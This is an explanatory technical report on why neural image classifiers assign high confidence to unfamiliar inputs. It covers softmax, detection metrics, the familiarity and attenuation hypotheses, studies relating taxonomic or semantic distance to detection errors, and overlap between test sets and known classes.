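# Why classifiers give confident predictions on unfamiliar inputs that resemble their training data, and how to test this with shared embeddings

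## What does it mean for a classifier to be confident about an unfamiliar input?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as species of bird or kinds of skin disease. Most current classifiers are neural networks. Training adjusts a network's internal numbers until it labels a large set of example pictures correctly. Along with a label, the network outputs a probability for each class, and "confidence" here means only the highest of these probabilities.

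Classifiers are sometimes given images that belong to none of their classes. *SmoothOperator* (Bahavan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a diagnostic tool trained on five skin conditions that then receives an image of a sixth. The tool may classify the image as one of the five, and may also assign a very high probability to the mistake. This confidence could come from a real resemblance between the unfamiliar input and the training data, or from something else, such as the way the network behaves far from any data. We need a measurement that can distinguish between these explanations.

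In an early demonstration, *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) used an evolutionary algorithm to generate images that look like static or abstract patterns to people, but that a leading network at the time labelled as familiar objects with over 99% confidence. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) measured the confidence of ordinary classifiers on noise and on natural images and text from other datasets. The term "out-of-distribution detection" dates from 2017, according to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021).

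### From picture to probability

It helps to cut the network in two, as Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, do. The first and much larger part, the encoder, turns the picture into a vector of features, called its embedding. In the networks that Bahavan and colleagues train, this vector has 2,048 entries. The second part is a single linear layer. It holds one weight vector $w_k$ and one offset $b_k$ for each class $k$, and from the embedding $h$ it computes a raw score, the logit:

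$$z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$$

The linear layer receives only the embedding, so two pictures with the same embedding get the same logits, however different they look to a person.

A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a classifier is trained to distinguish three reddish birds, and it gives a photograph logits of 7 for cardinal, 3 for tanager and 2 for finch. The exponentials are about 1,096.6, 20.1 and 7.4, which add up to 1,124.1, so the cardinal's probability is 1,096.6 / 1,124.1, or 0.976. Softmax converts differences between logits into ratios between probabilities, so a lead of four over the tanager makes the cardinal about 55 times as probable. If the other two classes have equal logits, a lead of one gives a confidence of 0.58, a lead of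 two gives 0.79, three gives 0.91 and four gives 0.96. Hendrycks and Gimpel explain that small additions to a logit can change the output so much because the exponential grows quickly.

With more classes, the top logit needs a larger lead to reach the same confidence. If the other 99 classes have equal logits, the top logit must be about 7.5 higher to reach 0.95. Well-trained networks routinely reach such leads. In *ADS-C* (2026), a paper on protecting classifiers from being copied, the median confidence on CIFAR-10 (a standard set of small photographs in ten classes) exceeds 0.99999. A confidence of 0.95 on an unfamiliar picture may therefore be low for that network, even though it sounds high.

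Softmax also discards the overall size of the logits, because it depends only on the differences between them. Subtracting five from every logit in the example gives 2, −2 and −3, but the cardinal's probability is still 0.976. A photograph with strong evidence for "cardinal" can therefore get the same probabilities as one with weak evidence for "cardinal" and even weaker evidence for the other classes. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, prefer to score pictures by the highest logit because it keeps some of the information about magnitude that softmax removes.

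### Why "none of these" is not an available answer

Softmax divides by the total, so the probabilities of the known classes always sum to one, and a lower probability for one bird means a higher total for the others. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, describe the softmax layer as closed because some known class gets the highest probability whatever the picture shows. In their examples, the network labels a photograph of rocks as a baseball and a fish from outside the known classes as a hammerhead shark.

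The least committal output is a flat one, which in the three-bird case gives each bird a third. Ordinary training contains no unknown pictures, so it puts no direct pressure on the network to give them flat outputs. Even a flat output would not quite mean "none of these", because softmax probabilities express which known class fits best, not whether any class fits. Li and colleagues looked at photographs in ImageNet (a large collection whose standard version has 1,000 classes) for which several of the labels are correct at once. Networks give these photographs flatter outputs than other known pictures, as they should, so scores based on flatness separate them only poorly from pictures of new classes.

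Engineers can replace the output layer with Bendale and Boult's OpenMax, which doesn't require the probabilities of the known classes to sum to one. It sets aside some probability for "unknown" when a picture's pattern of logits lies far from the average pattern for its top classes. A simpler remedy is to add a class for everything else, but how well this works depends heavily on the examples used to train it. Li and colleagues trained a network to tell keyboards from porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

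### New classes and changed conditions

We use the Caltech-UCSD Birds collection (CUB), which holds photographs of 200 bird species, as a running example. Vaze and colleagues train a classifier on 100 of the species and keep the other 100 for testing. They start from a network trained on photographs of places rather than on ImageNet, as is usual, because ImageNet includes some of the same birds and the network would already have seen species that are meant to be unfamiliar.

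For this bird classifier, a new photograph of one of the 100 species it was trained on is an in-distribution (ID) input, because it comes from the same source and classes as the training data. A photograph of one of the other 100 species is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input. The classifier will label it as one of its training species, so the label will always be wrong.

*ImageNet-OOD* (2023) gives the standard definitions of two ways inputs can differ from the training data. Under *semantic shift*, the new inputs share no labels with the training data, as with an unseen species photographed in good daylight with the same sort of camera. Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of the images changes but the relation between image and label, $P(y \mid x)$, stays the same, as with a known species photographed at dusk. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024)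 treats the two as independent axes, so an ink drawing of an unseen species would be far from the training data on both.

A high probability on the right answer may be deserved at dusk, but for the unseen species no answer on the list is right. Yang and colleagues note that most research on OOD detection concerns new classes, and this report usually uses "OOD" in that sense.

Whether a picture is OOD or just unfamiliar depends on the class list as much as on the picture. Li and Hoiem, in *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*, trained a network to sort animals into mammals, birds, fishes and herptiles (reptiles and amphibians), then tested it on species absent from training. An unseen sparrow would be OOD for a species classifier, but it still has a correct label here, "bird". The network still made confident mistakes, such as wrongly labelling one of the new animals a bird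 with 99.3% confidence. In a parallel test, a network trained to recognise gender from adult faces was 12 times as likely to be wrong in its 99%-confident predictions when the face came from an age group outside its training.

### Near and far

Unfamiliar inputs vary in how much they resemble the training data. For the bird classifier, an unseen warbler is *near* OOD, and a house number cropped from a street photograph is *far* OOD. *OpenOOD* (2022), a widely used set of benchmarks, counts a dataset as near-OOD if it differs from the training data only in its classes, and as far-OOD if its domain is also obviously different. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the near sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, two other collections of everyday objects. The far sets include handwritten digits, house numbers and textures.

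The labels "near" and "far" need some care when the question is whether resemblance causes confident errors. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) explains that current benchmarks for ImageNet, whose thousand classes cover so much ground, separate near from far inputs by how hard they are to detect, and not strictly by similarity of meaning. If "near" partly means "hard to detect", a finding that detectors fail more often on near inputs is partly true by definition.

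The bird data are better suited to this because people have labelled every CUB photograph for 312 visual attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. Vaze and colleagues average these labels within each species to get a profile, compare the profile of each unseen species with those of the known ones, and grade the unseen species as easy (32 species), medium (34) or hard (34). The hard species share the most attributes with a known species. The grading doesn't use a classifier, so it isn't circular to test whether classifiers make more confident errors on the hard species. However, people chose which attributes to record, and a network may rely on others.

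### Measuring how often the two kinds of input get mixed up

A detector separates ID from OOD inputs by giving each picture a score, such as its confidence, and accepting the picture as ID when the score reaches a threshold. Papers often report two summary figures. With 20 photographs of known bird species and five of unseen species, one can rank all 25 by confidence and count how many known birds score higher than each unseen one.

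| Unseen bird | Known birds scoring higher (of 20) | Accepted when the threshold admits 19 of 20 known birds? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | yes |
| B | 12 | yes |
| C | 17 | yes |
| D | 19 | no |
| E | 20 | no |

Pairing each of the 20 known birds with each of the 5 unseen ones gives 100 pairs, and the known bird scores higher in 8 + 12 + 17 + 19 + 20 = 76 of them. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is this proportion, 0.76. Hendrycks and Gimpel likewise describe it as the chance that a random positive example outscores a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

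The other figure, FPR@95, is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, here 19 of the 20. Birds A, B and C are accepted, so the FPR@95 is 3/5, or 60%. The FPR@95 can be poor even when the AUROC is good, because a few known birds with low scores are enough to lower the threshold.

Results vary widely with the task. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) introduced an early detector called ODIN and reported that it cut FPR@95 from 34.7% to 4.3%. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet and found an average FPR@95 above 60% for confidence and similar scores. On the unseen birds, Vaze and colleagues used the highest logit as the score and obtained an AUROC of 0.883 for the easy species and 0.793 for the medium and hard species combined. Bahavan and colleagues used softmax confidence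 and obtained 0.818 and 0.726 on the same two groups with their best training method, compared with 0.732 and 0.684 with ordinary training. The two papers start from differently trained networks, so the lower figures in the later paper don't show that detection got worse.

Both measures depend only on the order of the scores, so a classifier can do well on them even when it is highly confident on unfamiliar inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits. Its mean confidence was 91%, but the AUROC was 0.90 because most real digits scored even higher. A CIFAR-10 classifier averaged 72% confidence on photographs of scenes, with an AUROC of 0.95. A study of confident errors therefore has to report the probabilities as well as the AUROC.

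## Why would resemblance to training data produce confidence?

The product $w_k \cdot h$ in a logit is a sum over features. Each entry $h_j$ of the embedding is the activation of one feature, which measures how strongly a learned pattern appears in the picture. Multiplying it by the feature's weight for class $k$ gives the feature's contribution to that class's logit, $w_{kj}h_j$. In many image networks, an activation is zero when the pattern is missing and positive when it is present. A picture therefore gets a high logit for "cardinal" if it contains enough of the patterns with positive weights for that class, which are the class's familiar features. Features with negative weights can lower the logit, but the sum has no term for anything the encoder never learned to detect.

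A toy classifier with four features and no offsets sorts birds into two classes, cardinal and blue jay. The table gives its weights, then the activations for a known cardinal and for birds of three unseen species.

| | Weight for cardinal | Weight for blue jay | Known cardinal | Red crested bird | Red-capped bird | White seabird |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red plumage | 2 | −2 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
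| Crest | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue plumage | −2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Barred wings | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Cardinal logit | | | 8 | 7 | 3 | −0.1 |
| Blue jay logit | | | −4 | −3 | −3 | 0.1 |
| Confidence | | | 0.99999 | 0.99995 | 0.998 | 0.55 |

Suppose the red crested bird also has a long forked tail, which neither cardinals nor blue jays have. A birdwatcher would notice the tail, but the classifier has no feature for it, so the tail adds nothing to either logit. The classifier labels the bird a cardinal with almost the same score it would give a real one. The seabird activates the classifier's features very little, so the two classes get nearly equal probabilities.

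The red-capped bird's top logit is less than half the cardinal's, so a detector that used the size of the logit might catch it. Its confidence is still 0.998 because red plumage counts for one class and against the other. The crest adds the same amount to both logits, so it has no effect on confidence. To get a confident prediction, an input therefore has to resemble the training data in the features that separate one known class from the rest. Training encourages the network to learn those features and does little to encourage it to learn others. For example, if no known species has a forked tail, a forked-tail detector does nothing to reduce the training error.

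### The familiarity hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer named this idea the familiarity hypothesis in 2022. They wanted to explain why the highest logit, the score that Vaze and colleagues had recommended a year earlier, separates known classes from new ones as well as it does. Under the hypothesis, a new object gets a low score mainly because it lacks familiar features, and its new features matter little. The hypothesis also predicts that a new object with most of the familiar features will be mistaken for a known one.

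Vaze and colleagues trained a network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and found that pictures from the other four had embeddings (vectors of activations) with a much smaller norm. Dietterich and Guyer later looked for the reason by counting activations in their own network, also with six known and four new classes. Pictures of known classes had about 10 features with an activation above 1, compared with about 6 for pictures of new classes. The gap held at all but the very lowest thresholds.

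Unknown inputs do not always have shorter embeddings than known ones. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) point out in *COSTARR* that PostMax, an earlier detector from some of the same researchers, relies on unknown inputs having *longer* embeddings, while other papers report the opposite. They find that some known classes have shorter embeddings than unknown inputs and some have longer ones, and they see no consistent pattern. That weakens the norm as evidence, though perhaps not the hypothesis, because the norm combines the features a class depends on with those irrelevant to it, and the hypothesis concerns only the former. Testing the hypothesis properly requires identifying the features each class depends on.

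### Sorting features by blurring the object

Dietterich and Guyer used PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs in which people have traced the outline of each object. They trained a classifier on eight classes, including bird, dog and train, and held back seven others, including cat, bus and sofa, to use as new classes. After they removed photographs with several objects, only 3,794 suitable ones were left, so they added about 295,000 from matching ImageNet classes.

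They then made a copy of each known picture with the object heavily blurred and the background untouched, and compared the activations. They call a feature a presence feature for a class if blurring lowers its activation by more than 0.02 on average across that class, and an absence feature if blurring raises it by more than 0.02. For example, a feature that responds to bare sky where a bird's body would be might be an absence feature. The remaining features hardly react to blurring, some because they respond only to the background. Because blurring leaves the object's outline in place, the method can miss features that respond to the outline.

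Combining this with the sign of the weight gives four types.

| | Positive weight for the class | Negative weight for the class |
|---|---|---|
| Activation falls when the object is blurred | Positive presence: blurring lowers the logit | Negative presence: blurring raises the logit |
| Activation rises when the object is blurred | Positive absence: blurring raises the logit | Negative absence: blurring lowers the logit |

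The probabilities depend only on differences between logits, so a weight's sign is meaningful only when compared with the other classes' weights. In Dietterich and Guyer's network, the weights for each feature sum to almost zero across the classes, so a positive weight does raise a class's logit relative to the others.

If the hypothesis is right, a new object should affect the logit much as blurring does. Positive presence features should stay quiet, negative absence features should become active, and the other two types should matter little. To check, Dietterich and Guyer took each feature's average contribution on known pictures of a class and subtracted its contribution on the new picture:

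$$\delta_j = \overline{w_{kj}h_j} - w_{kj}h_j$$

A positive $\delta_j$ means that the feature adds less to the logit than it usually does. They summed these differences within each type.

The new picture with the lowest top logit was image 838. Positive presence features lowered its logit by 6.232, negative absence features by 1.114, negative presence features by 0.130, and positive absence features by 0.050. Familiar features that did not appear therefore make up 83% of the drop across the four types, and the two types named by the hypothesis make up 98%. Because this image was chosen for its low logit, a large drop was guaranteed, and only the split between the types is informative. The split does not show that many features that normally count as negative absence features were less active than usual in image 838, which raised its logit.

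More importantly, across all 857 new pictures, positive presence features explain virtually all of the variation in the score. These features contributed less than usual in the new pictures with low logits, and in those with the highest logits they contributed more than they do in an average picture of the known class. So the new objects that the classifier scores highest activate a known class's features more strongly than its typical members do. Detection accuracy followed the same curve.

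This is the most direct evidence for the mechanism, but it has limits. A logit is a sum over features, so some group of features had to account for the change, and the analysis found only that it was this group. It describes what the features did in new pictures, without switching any of them on or off. It also measures logits rather than confidence, which can stay high after the logit has fallen a long way, as it did for the red-capped bird. Dietterich and Guyer did test some predictions by experiment, for example that hiding a known object makes the classifier treat it as new.

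*All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024), from a different group, tested a classifier of handwritten digits on characters from other scripts and on various kinds of noise. The characters, which share strokes with digits, were harder to detect as unfamiliar. This fits the hypothesis but is weaker support than the PASCAL result, because the number of familiar features is inferred from the kind of dataset.

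### Which new objects get through

A classifier can give a confident prediction on an image of a new object because the object shares features with a known class, or because a known object appears beside it. In the second case, Dietterich and Guyer point out, the known object activates all its usual features, so the top logit stays high and the classifier misses the new object. Suppose the white seabird from the toy classifier appears in the same photograph as a cardinal. Even if sharing the frame halves the cardinal's activations, and we ignore the seabird's tiny ones, the logits are 4 and −2 and the confidence is 0.998. Dietterich and Guyer suggest locating the objects first and scoring each one separately.

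Medical images provide real examples because they often contain stray marks, or artefacts, beside what the doctor is examining. *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) describes classifiers trained only on clean images and then tested on images with artefacts. The researchers made a copy of each test image with the artefact edited out to isolate its effect. Some artefacts raised the softmax confidence, in part because of correlations in the training data. An unfamiliar mark can evidently supply features that count towards a known class.

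In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that marks were easier to detect when they looked like the object of interest, though one might expect the opposite. They trained networks to tell malignant from benign skin lesions and tested them on photographs with ink marks and colour charts. One of the 40 detection methods they studied uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an embedding lies from the average of each known class. Its AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink, which resembles the lesions, than for black ink. (Dietterich and Guyer had predicted, and found, that this method would detect new classes less well than the highest logit.) To rule out some other difference between the photographs as the cause, Anthony and colleagues recoloured the charts digitally and tested the methods again.

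Their explanation is that colour changes move embeddings in directions where those of known pictures already vary widely, and many distance-based methods give less weight to those directions. Methods based on confidence showed smaller drops. The result is therefore better evidence about distance scores than about why classifiers are confident, but it rules out the simple rule that more similar-looking inputs are harder to detect. The lesion's features keep the logit high whatever the colour of the ink, but the ink's effect on the embedding determines whether a detector flags it.

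The familiar features can be in the background instead of on the object. *DCAC* (2026) examines unfamiliar pictures that a network assigns to the same known class, some with high confidence and some without. On average, the unconfident ones looked more like the overconfident ones than like real members of the class. This may be because networks learn the backgrounds common to pictures of a class, and so give the same label to unfamiliar pictures with those backgrounds. For instance, a bird classifier might learn that warblers appear among leaves, and then confidently label any small bird among leaves a warbler. Comparing only the birds would miss the resemblance that explains the label.

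The familiar features in an input don't have to make it look like any single known class. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) tested ImageNet networks on microscope images and on rangoli, coloured patterns drawn on floors in India. Neither is an ImageNet class. The activations varied much more from one rangoli to the next than they do within a known class, and the predicted labels were scattered over many unrelated classes. The networks may still have extracted useful visual features from these pictures, but each picture seems to have matched a different mixture of them. If resemblance explains these predictions, the rangoli resemble parts or textures from the known classes rather than any one class as a whole.

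### Where the information about novelty is lost

Dietterich and Guyer think that learning features from data that contains no new classes inherently leads a network to rely on familiarity. Later researchers disagree about where a network loses the information that an input is new.

Rabinowitz and colleagues attribute this confidence to small weights in the last layer. Each feature matters to some classes and is nearly irrelevant to others. Training gives every class many weights close to zero, which keeps the irrelevant features from interfering. A feature with such a weight barely changes that class's logit, however strongly it activates. If an unseen bird has a cardinal's plumage but also activates a feature that the network uses for ducks, that feature hardly changes the cardinal logit and may not raise the duck logit enough to compete. Under this *attenuation hypothesis*, the small weights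 that help tell the known classes apart also discard information that could expose an unknown input.

They illustrate it with class 389 of ImageNet, comparing 40 pictures of that class with the unknown pictures that a network most confidently assigned to it. The average logits were 8.959 for the real members and 8.143 for the unknown pictures, which is too close to separate them reliably. The embeddings of the two groups looked clearly different. COSTARR, their detection method, tries to use that difference. It joins the embedding and the list of contributions into one long vector $c$ and compares this with the average vector $\bar{c}_m$ for the top class $m$:

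$$S = \lambda \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 + \cos(c, \bar{c}_m)\bigr)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the top logit, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The average score on the same pictures was 0.647 for real members and 0.369 for unknown ones.

Comparisons across whole datasets are better evidence than an example from one class. Rabinowitz and colleagues used a measure that rewards both labelling known pictures correctly and rejecting unknown ones. With ResNet-50, an older network, and a set of unknown pictures chosen to avoid overlap with ImageNet, using the highest logit scored 0.625 and COSTARR scored 0.699. Comparing only the embeddings with the class average scored 0.681, and comparing only the contributions scored 0.365. This shows that, on this network, the embedding holds information that the contributions lack.

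The results differ with a newer network, Hiera-H, where the contributions alone reached 0.807, close to COSTARR's 0.812 and well above the 0.706 for the highest logit. If small weights had destroyed the useful information, the contributions should have done badly here too. Much of the loss in this network seems to come from adding the contributions into a single number, which hides whether they form the usual pattern for the class. This loss still occurs in the last layer, but it is not quite the one the attenuation hypothesis describes.

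The hypothesis also allows for confidence without the features that the class normally depends on. An unknown input could in principle get a high logit because very large activations can overcome small weights. A high logit therefore doesn't prove that familiar features are present, and checking this requires looking at each feature's contribution to the logit.

Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, argue that the information is lost earlier, in the encoder. If the encoder doesn't represent a new pattern, no method can recover it from the embedding. In one of their examples, rockets are the only normal class. Aeroplanes have embeddings close to those of rockets, so a detector that measures only familiarity treats them as normal.

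Sivaprasad and Fritz address this by measuring how much of the picture the network used. They use B-cos networks, whose whole computation on a given picture reduces to a single linear map, which tends to line up with the parts of the picture that drove the output. Their novelty score is one minus the cosine similarity between this map and the picture, so it rises as the map accounts for less of the picture. They add it to an ordinary familiarity score based on distances to training embeddings, and report up to 40% fewer missed anomalies on difficult benchmarks.

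The benefit of the combined method varies between benchmarks. On bird species, its AUROC is 0.987, barely above the 0.985 of the best earlier familiarity-based method. On manufactured objects with small defects, it scores 0.893, compared with 0.864 for the earlier method. We would expect novelty to help most with these objects, since a scratched metal nut still has nearly all the features of a normal one. A method designed for such defects does far better than either, at 0.991, by comparing small patches of the image.

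This disagreement affects how to measure resemblance. If the last layer loses the information, distances between the classifier's own embeddings can still show that an input is new. If the encoder loses it, the new input and the known one have nearly the same embedding, and only a different encoder could separate them. Both losses probably occur, in proportions that depend on the network. Dietterich and Guyer's remedy, training on additional classes, changes the encoder.

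### A parallel in language models

Large language models show something similar when a question contains a name. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found internal features in Google's Gemma 2 models that are active almost only for people, films, songs and cities about which the model can recall facts, and other features that are active almost only for those about which it cannot. Strengthening an "unknown" feature made the smaller model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unfamiliar names, and even a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening a "known" feature made it invent facts about a player who does not exist, although it reduced refusals only slightly overall. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. That model declines to answer by default, and features for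 known names suppress this default, sometimes even when the model recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. In one such case it credited Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, with a paper he did not write. This evidence is in one respect stronger than the PASCAL analysis, because the researchers changed the features and saw the answers change. The parallel is loose, however, because an ordinary classifier has no default refusal for familiarity to suppress. A language model can also distinguish unfamiliar names internally and still answer questions about them. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested twelve models on real and invented Polish names. Internal activity distinguished the real names from the invented ones in all four model families, but only one model, Gemma-4-12B, declined to answer on its own. Shifting its activity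 towards "familiar" cut its refusals on unknown names from 73% to zero.

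## Are confident errors more common on inputs closer to the training data?

If familiar features produce the confidence, a classifier should make confident errors more often on new classes that share more features with the known ones. Checking this requires a measure of similarity that does not come from the classifier's own mistakes. Researchers have tried measuring similarity with biological taxonomy, lists of visual attributes, a dictionary arranged as a tree, and the outputs of other networks.

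Most of their studies report only AUROC or FPR@95, often with the highest logit as the score, so they bear on confidence somewhat indirectly.

### Unseen species at seven distances

The most detailed test is in *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition* (2024), by Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues. They used iNat2021, a collection of about 2.7 million photographs of 10,000 species from the citizen-science platform iNaturalist. They trained some networks on 745 bird species and others on 1,501 insect species, then tested both on species left out of training.

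Distance was measured in "hops", the number of steps up the biological tree from an unseen species to the first group it shares with any training species. An unseen warbler is one hop away if the training data includes another species in its genus, and two hops away if its closest relative in the training data shares its family but not its genus.

| Hops | Smallest group shared with a training species | Unseen species in the bird test | Unseen species in the insect test |
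|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Genus | 297 | 505 |
| 2 | Family | 180 | 333 |
| 3 | Order | 170 | 99 |
| 4 | Class (still a bird or an insect) | 94 | 88 |
| 5 | Phylum | 930 | 226 |
| 6 | Kingdom (another kind of animal) | 2,972 | 2,636 |
| 7 | Domain (plants and fungi) | 4,607 | 4,587 |

Lang and colleagues trained their ResNet-50 networks from scratch, which ensured that none had already been trained on the "unseen" species. This was possible because they had 210,323 training photographs of birds and 398,952 of insects, far more than CUB offers.

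At one hop, the highest logit gave an AUROC of 0.680 for birds and 0.753 for insects, averaged over five networks, so an unseen bird from a familiar genus outscored a known bird in about 32% of random pairs. Combining five networks raised the figures only to 0.701 and 0.780. The AUROC generally rose with distance in both groups, and it also did so when Lang and colleagues scored pictures by nearest-neighbour distance or by how much several networks disagreed. Because the known pictures come from the same species at every distance, the lower AUROC at one hop means that the closest unseen species get higher scores.

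Lang and colleagues use the term "familiarity trap" to describe how a network tends to confidently mistake a new class for a very similar known one. They point out that similarity helps in transfer learning, where a network adapts more easily to a new task if the new images resemble the old ones.

The one exception to the trend was a fall in AUROC between six hops and seven, which means plants and fungi were harder to detect than distantly related animals. Lang and colleagues suggest that plants could be familiar to the network because they often appear in the background of bird and insect photographs. If so, the drop fits the familiarity hypothesis and shows only that taxonomy is an imperfect measure of the resemblance that matters. But they offered this explanation after seeing the result and did not test it, for instance by removing the backgrounds. Since the hypothesis could explain either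 a rise or a fall, testing it requires a separate measurement of how familiar the plants are.

The lower AUROC for birds than for insects probably has another cause, which may be that the networks learned the birds less well. They labelled 82.9% of known insects correctly but only 67.4% of known birds, and Vaze and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on known classes and AUROC on new ones across several standard benchmarks. Accuracy can't explain the trend within each group, because a network's accuracy on known species is the same whichever unseen species it is tested on.

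The labels used in training also affect how often a network mistakes an unseen bird for a known one, so the bird's distance from the training photographs is not enough to predict this. Lang and colleagues trained more networks on the same bird photographs with coarser labels (genus, family or order instead of species). The networks trained on species labels were the best at detecting unseen birds, even birds from a new family or order. Lang and colleagues attribute this to better accuracy on the known classes. Another possible explanation is that telling species apart forces the encoder to learn more features, some of which help detect new birds.

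### Attributes, dictionaries and other networks

The easy, medium and hard bird species described earlier come from one of the four tests in the Semantic Shift Benchmark, which Vaze and colleagues designed. The car and aircraft tests also grade new classes by the visual attributes they share with known ones. The ImageNet test uses WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a tree. Vaze and colleagues added up the path lengths from each candidate class to all 1,000 known classes, and used the totals to pick 1,000 easy classes and 1,000 hard ones.

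| Test | Known classes | AUROC, easy classes | AUROC, harder classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 100 | 0.883 | 0.793 |
| Cars | 98 | 0.940 | 0.822 |
| Aircraft | 50 | 0.907 | 0.823 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 0.787 | 0.728 |

In all four tests, the AUROC is 0.06 to 0.12 lower for the harder classes (medium and hard combined, for birds and aircraft). The number of new classes mattered much less. When Vaze and colleagues went from 1,000 randomly chosen new ImageNet classes to 10,000, the AUROC fell by about 0.006.

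The ImageNet grading uses total distance to all 1,000 known classes, so it could count a new class as easy even when it is very close to one of them, if it is far from the other 999. Under the familiarity hypothesis, a single close class is enough to cause a confident error, so Lang and colleagues' distance to the nearest relative fits the hypothesis better.

Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured similarity with a separate group of classifiers. They trained five networks on the known and new classes together, with correct labels for both. They then took held-out pictures of a new class and recorded how much probability these networks still gave to the known classes. The logarithm of the average is the *confusion log probability* (CLP):

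$$\text{CLP} = \log\left(\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\;\sum_{k \in C_{\text{in}}} c_k(x)\right)$$

Here $D$ is the set of held-out pictures, $C_{\text{in}}$ is the set of known classes, and $c_k(x)$ is the probability of class $k$ for picture $x$, averaged over the five networks. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, leopards have a CLP of −1.93 and oak trees −5.34. If the logarithms are natural, the five networks assign the known classes a total probability of about 14.5% for a leopard and 0.5% for an oak. This makes sense because CIFAR-10 contains cats and dogs but nothing much like an oak.

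Winkens and colleagues then tested an ordinary network that had seen only CIFAR-10. Their detector scored each picture by how densely the embeddings of a known class cluster around its own embedding. Detection tended to get worse as the CLP rose. It was worse than chance on classes very similar to the known ones, such as leopards, so a typical leopard scored higher than a typical picture from a known class. Dietterich and Guyer found a similar pattern in the logits of their PASCAL VOC network.

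The AUROC for softmax confidence changed less with distance. It was 0.864 for separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 and 0.899 for separating CIFAR-10 from house numbers. This is a small difference for a large change in distance, since every class of house number has a lower CLP than every class in CIFAR-100. Winkens and colleagues report a lower AUROC, 0.771, for a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10. That comparison changes the training data as well as the distance, so it is weak evidence about the effect of either.

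The CLP is only partly independent of the detection errors it is meant to predict. It measures how often classifiers confuse two classes even after training on both, and different image classifiers probably make many of the same mistakes. A link between the CLP and detection errors shows that some pairs of classes are hard for networks in general, but it does not identify the features responsible.

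In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) grouped whole datasets using CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. They computed four distances between the CLIP embeddings of each training set and each unfamiliar set. Two compare the overall distributions, one compares images with the average embedding of each known class, and one compares images with the names of the known classes. A clustering algorithm then used these distances to sort the unfamiliar sets into near, mid and far groups.

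The grouping was fairly stable across three versions of CLIP, which put the datasets in similar orders on every distance except the one based on class names. The grouping also depends on the training data, as it should. House numbers count as mid for networks trained on CIFAR and as far for networks trained on Tiny ImageNet.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier mainly used the groups to rank detectors. In their convolutional networks, logit-based scores did best on the near sets, and scores based on embedding geometry became more competitive on the mid and far sets. The choice of score can therefore change how steeply errors appear to fall with distance. They warn that CLIP may be less reliable for fine distinctions, such as those between variants of an aircraft, and that its distances may not match a given classifier's errors.

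### When the classifier is right and the test set is wrong

Some apparent errors are correct answers, because the supposedly unfamiliar image contains an object from a known class. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, looked for objects from the 1,000 known classes in 400 random pictures from each of the test sets that researchers commonly use as unfamiliar inputs for ImageNet classifiers. They ignored unclear cases.

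| Test set | Contents | Pictures with a known object |
|---|---|---|
| Places | Scenes | 59.5% |
| Species | Plants, animals and fungi | 57.0% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, easy | Other ImageNet classes | 53.4% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard | Other ImageNet classes | 41.6% |
| COOD | Other ImageNet classes | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | Other ImageNet classes | 32.1% |
| 360OpenSet | Classes from an older version of ImageNet | 26.9% |
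| Textures | Objects with 47 kinds of pattern | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | Other ImageNet pictures that a network labelled confidently | 20.2% |
| Textures, after others removed four overlapping patterns | Objects with 43 kinds of pattern | 20.0% |
| OpenImage-O | General photographs | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | Plants | 2.5% |

Some of the overlap comes from the class lists. Places includes hayfields, for example, and "hay" is an ImageNet class. In other cases, the image happens to contain an object from an ImageNet class. The "striped" class in Textures often shows zebras, which ImageNet also includes, so a confident "zebra" prediction on those images is correct.

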